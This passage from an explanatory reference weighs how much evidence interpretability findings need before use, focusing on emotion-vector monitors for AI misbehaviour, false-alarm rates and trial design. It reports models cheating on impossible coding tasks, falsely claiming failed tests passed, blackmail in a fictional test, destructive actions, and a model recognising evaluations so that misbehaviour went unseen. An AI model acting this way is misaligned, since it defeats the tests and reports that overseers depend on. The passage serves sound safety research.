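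Even these tasks can be easier than they look. In one hidden-goal exercise, the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do part of the job with a clever text search. Gao wants stricter measures that apply to the explanation itself. One is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanation, then check whether the model still performs as well. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available.

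The objection is stronger as advice about research than as advice about practices. A finding with no current use can still be worth having, and a field that funded only improvements in scores would miss such findings. Someone deciding whether to install a monitor mainly needs to know whether it will help. Gao's point still matters to that person, because a safeguard has to keep working as models change. They can find out that it has failed only by retesting it regularly, although understanding the models might help them predict a failure.

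### A graded rule

The more harm a practice could do if it fails, and the harder it is to reverse, the more evidence it should have. This rule is this reference's own synthesis of the proposals.

| What someone wants to do | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Put forward a hypothesis | An internal finding, with its assumptions stated | Desperation may lead agents to cheat |
| Adopt a cheap habit that is easy to drop | A small outcome test against the plain alternative | Encouraging a coding agent |
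| Install a safeguard or release a model | A preregistered test in realistic conditions, with null models, simple baselines and a count of side effects | Relying on a monitor for desperation |

*Preregistered* means that the testers record what they will measure, and how they will judge it, before they see any results.

The reason for grading the evidence is that tests cost something too. Suppose someone is about to adopt a practice that has a probability *p* of working. If it doesn't work, it will do harm *c* before anyone notices. An accurate test with cost *k* is then worth running when

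(1 − *p*)*c* > *k*

If a practice can be reversed, *c* is lower, because the harm stops once somebody notices it. Recommending the practice to others raises *c*, because they may all follow the advice. A programmer can reasonably try a kindly worded prompt for an afternoon on a hunch, but a newsletter writer needs a test result before recommending it to thousands of readers.

The test for a habit can be modest. If an agent completes about 70% of its tasks, roughly 330 tasks with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,700 tasks with each. A benefit too small to appear in a few hundred tasks may still be real, but most users could ignore it.

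Safeguards need more evidence because a narrow test can make a harmful one look excellent. *Breaking Bad* subtracted its "going badly" direction from the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B while the model worked on an impossible programming task. The model normally cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount cut this to 39%, and subtracting twice as much cut it to zero. But at the higher amount, the model stopped cheating because it no longer recognised failure, and in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when it had failed.

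A developer who measured only cheating would have chosen the higher dose. Checking that the model could still do honest work would not have helped much, because the model completed a solvable version of the same task in all 20 attempts, and there it was correct to believe that the tests had passed. The problem appeared only when the model had to notice its own failure.

The strict standard applies to evidence that people offer as reassurance. A precaution such as delaying a release can be reasonable on much weaker evidence, as with the alarming readings discussed earlier.

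### Emotion vectors as an early warning

In their account for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest tracking emotion vectors while a model is in training or in use. A spike in the vectors for desperation or panic "could serve as an early warning" of misbehaviour and prompt closer checks of the model's output. They think one general signal might work better than a list of specific things to watch for. They present this kind of monitoring as a possibility, and their finding is enough to support that. Relying on such a monitor would require the evidence in the last row of the table.

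The best argument for the monitor is that it might detect things a reader of the transcript would miss. When steered toward desperation, Sonnet 4.5 could cheat while its written reasoning remained calm. In one programming task without steering, the "desperate" vector's activation rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests.

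However, the desperation vector also became active when the model read an executive's desperate emails in the blackmail scenario, and when Claude noticed in a coding session that it was using up its token budget, neither of which is misbehaviour. A desperation alarm might also have missed Claude Mythos Preview's destructive actions, which came with rising activity in positive emotion vectors.

False alarms matter a great deal when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 90 bad sessions and 1,998 good ones.

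| | Bad sessions | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| No alert | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts (4.3%) are real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

A monitor like this could still be useful, depending on what happens after an alert. If the company automatically ended every flagged session, it would interrupt 22 innocent ones for each bad one. If people reviewed the flagged sessions at ten minutes each, they would find a bad one about every four hours, compared with every 167 hours if they picked sessions at random. A second automatic check with the same error rates would leave 81 real alerts and 40 false ones if its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's. They might well be related, since a session with a desperate user could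 cause errors in both.

*Breaking Bad* comes closest to testing the idea, although its main signal represents a task going badly, which only partly overlaps with desperation. It compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the cheating runs, the signal began to diverge from its level in the other runs about five turns before the cheat, which might leave time to intervene. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The part of the signal that overlapped with emotion vectors separated them slightly better, at 0.80.

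No fixed level would have worked as an alarm, because 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which cheating occurred in the others. The score of 0.77 also overstates how well a live monitor would do, because the researchers measured the rise up to the moment of the cheat, which can't be known in advance. Half of their runs involved cheating, compared with one session in 1,000 in the invented example.

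Results for other models were worse. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the signal was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Google's Gemma-4-31B showed a moderate difference on the impossible programming task. On a business task, the signal distinguished Gemma's cheating runs only at the moment of the cheat, too late for a warning. Most of those cheats came after one rejection or none, so pressure had little time to build.

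### A trial of the monitor

A company could first test the monitor on recorded sessions, which would be inexpensive and might be enough to rule it out. It would compare the "desperate" vector with its existing text monitor and with a simple count of failed attempts. If the vector mostly shows that the agent keeps failing, a few lines of code that count failures could do the same job. The company should also try random directions, and vectors from an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the signal comes from the words alone.

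If the vector did better than all of these, the company could run a live trial. It would randomly assign sessions to two groups and give reviewers the same number of hours for each. The existing monitor would select the sessions to review in one group, and the monitor and the emotion vectors would select them together in the other. Before starting, the company would fix the alarm threshold and define a bad session. The main result would be the number of bad sessions that reviewers stopped before any harm occurred. The company would also count the honest sessions it interrupted.

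Such a trial would have to be large. If one session in 1,000 is bad, and the vectors raise the share of bad sessions that reviewers stop from 60% to 80%, the company would need about 550,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It could not measure the missed cases just by reading sessions without alerts, because in the invented example a reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 of them to expect to find one bad session. The company could plant bad sessions, but the model might recognise them as tests.

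The result would apply only to the model in the trial, and only while the company did not train on the signal. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask what it represents. A monitor could then stop raising alerts even though the behaviour had not improved.

### Who should provide the evidence

Anyone who goes from a finding to a practice should provide the evidence for that step. With the emotion vectors, this responsibility fell mainly on the writers who turned a steering result into advice for users. But researchers can make unsupported advice less likely by saying what they did not test. A sentence such as "We did not compare kind prompts with neutral ones" is easy to add, and a journalist can quote it. Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to name the people who could act on a finding, since ordinary users, unlike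 developers, can't change a model's activations.

Press offices should report each number together with the conditions that produced it. Readers can't interpret the 22% blackmail rate, for example, without knowing that it came from a fictional test of an unreleased version of the model. A company's press office also has a commercial interest in making the company's research sound useful, so it should be especially careful with titles and subtitles, which are all that many people read.

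Journalists can ask which two things the researchers compared. If a headline says that encouragement improves a chatbot's work, the researchers should have compared its work with and without encouragement. Platformer's subheading did not meet this standard, although the article was more careful. Editors often write headlines and subheadings after the reporter has finished, so they need to ask the same question.

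Only practitioners can see whether a practice helps with their own work. They should record which model they tested it on, when, and against what alternative, then repeat the test when the model changes. A company that relies on a monitor should also publish the monitor's error rates so that customers and outside researchers can judge it.

### The cost of demanding too much proof

Strict standards can also do harm. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

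The vector might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour if it also contained concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt this but think it is important to check. If Anthropic had required a preregistered trial before using the method, it would have had only the misleading zero when it decided about release. The graded rule allows this use because the result gave the company a reason to worry, but it would not allow anyone to cite 8% as proof that the true rate is low.

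Too much caution can also keep people from using practices that would help them. If people would otherwise reject an untested practice with a possible benefit *b*, an accurate test is worth running only when the expected benefit, *pb*, exceeds the effort of testing, *k*. For many small habits, a formal trial would take more effort than its result could justify, and users are better off simply trying them.

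Expensive tests also favour large companies. Orgad and colleagues note that most internal methods require access to a model's weights and activations. Few outsiders have that access to the most capable models, and almost none could run a trial with 550,000 real sessions. If journals or regulators accepted only such trials, they would depend on evidence from the companies whose products they were judging. Independent researchers can still test a method on open models and report failures, which are a good reason to ask a company for its own results.

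A trial also does not have to delay a safeguard. A company can turn on a promising monitor for half of its sessions and set a date in advance for deciding whether to extend or remove it. Those sessions get any protection the monitor offers, while the company compares them with the other half to see whether it works.
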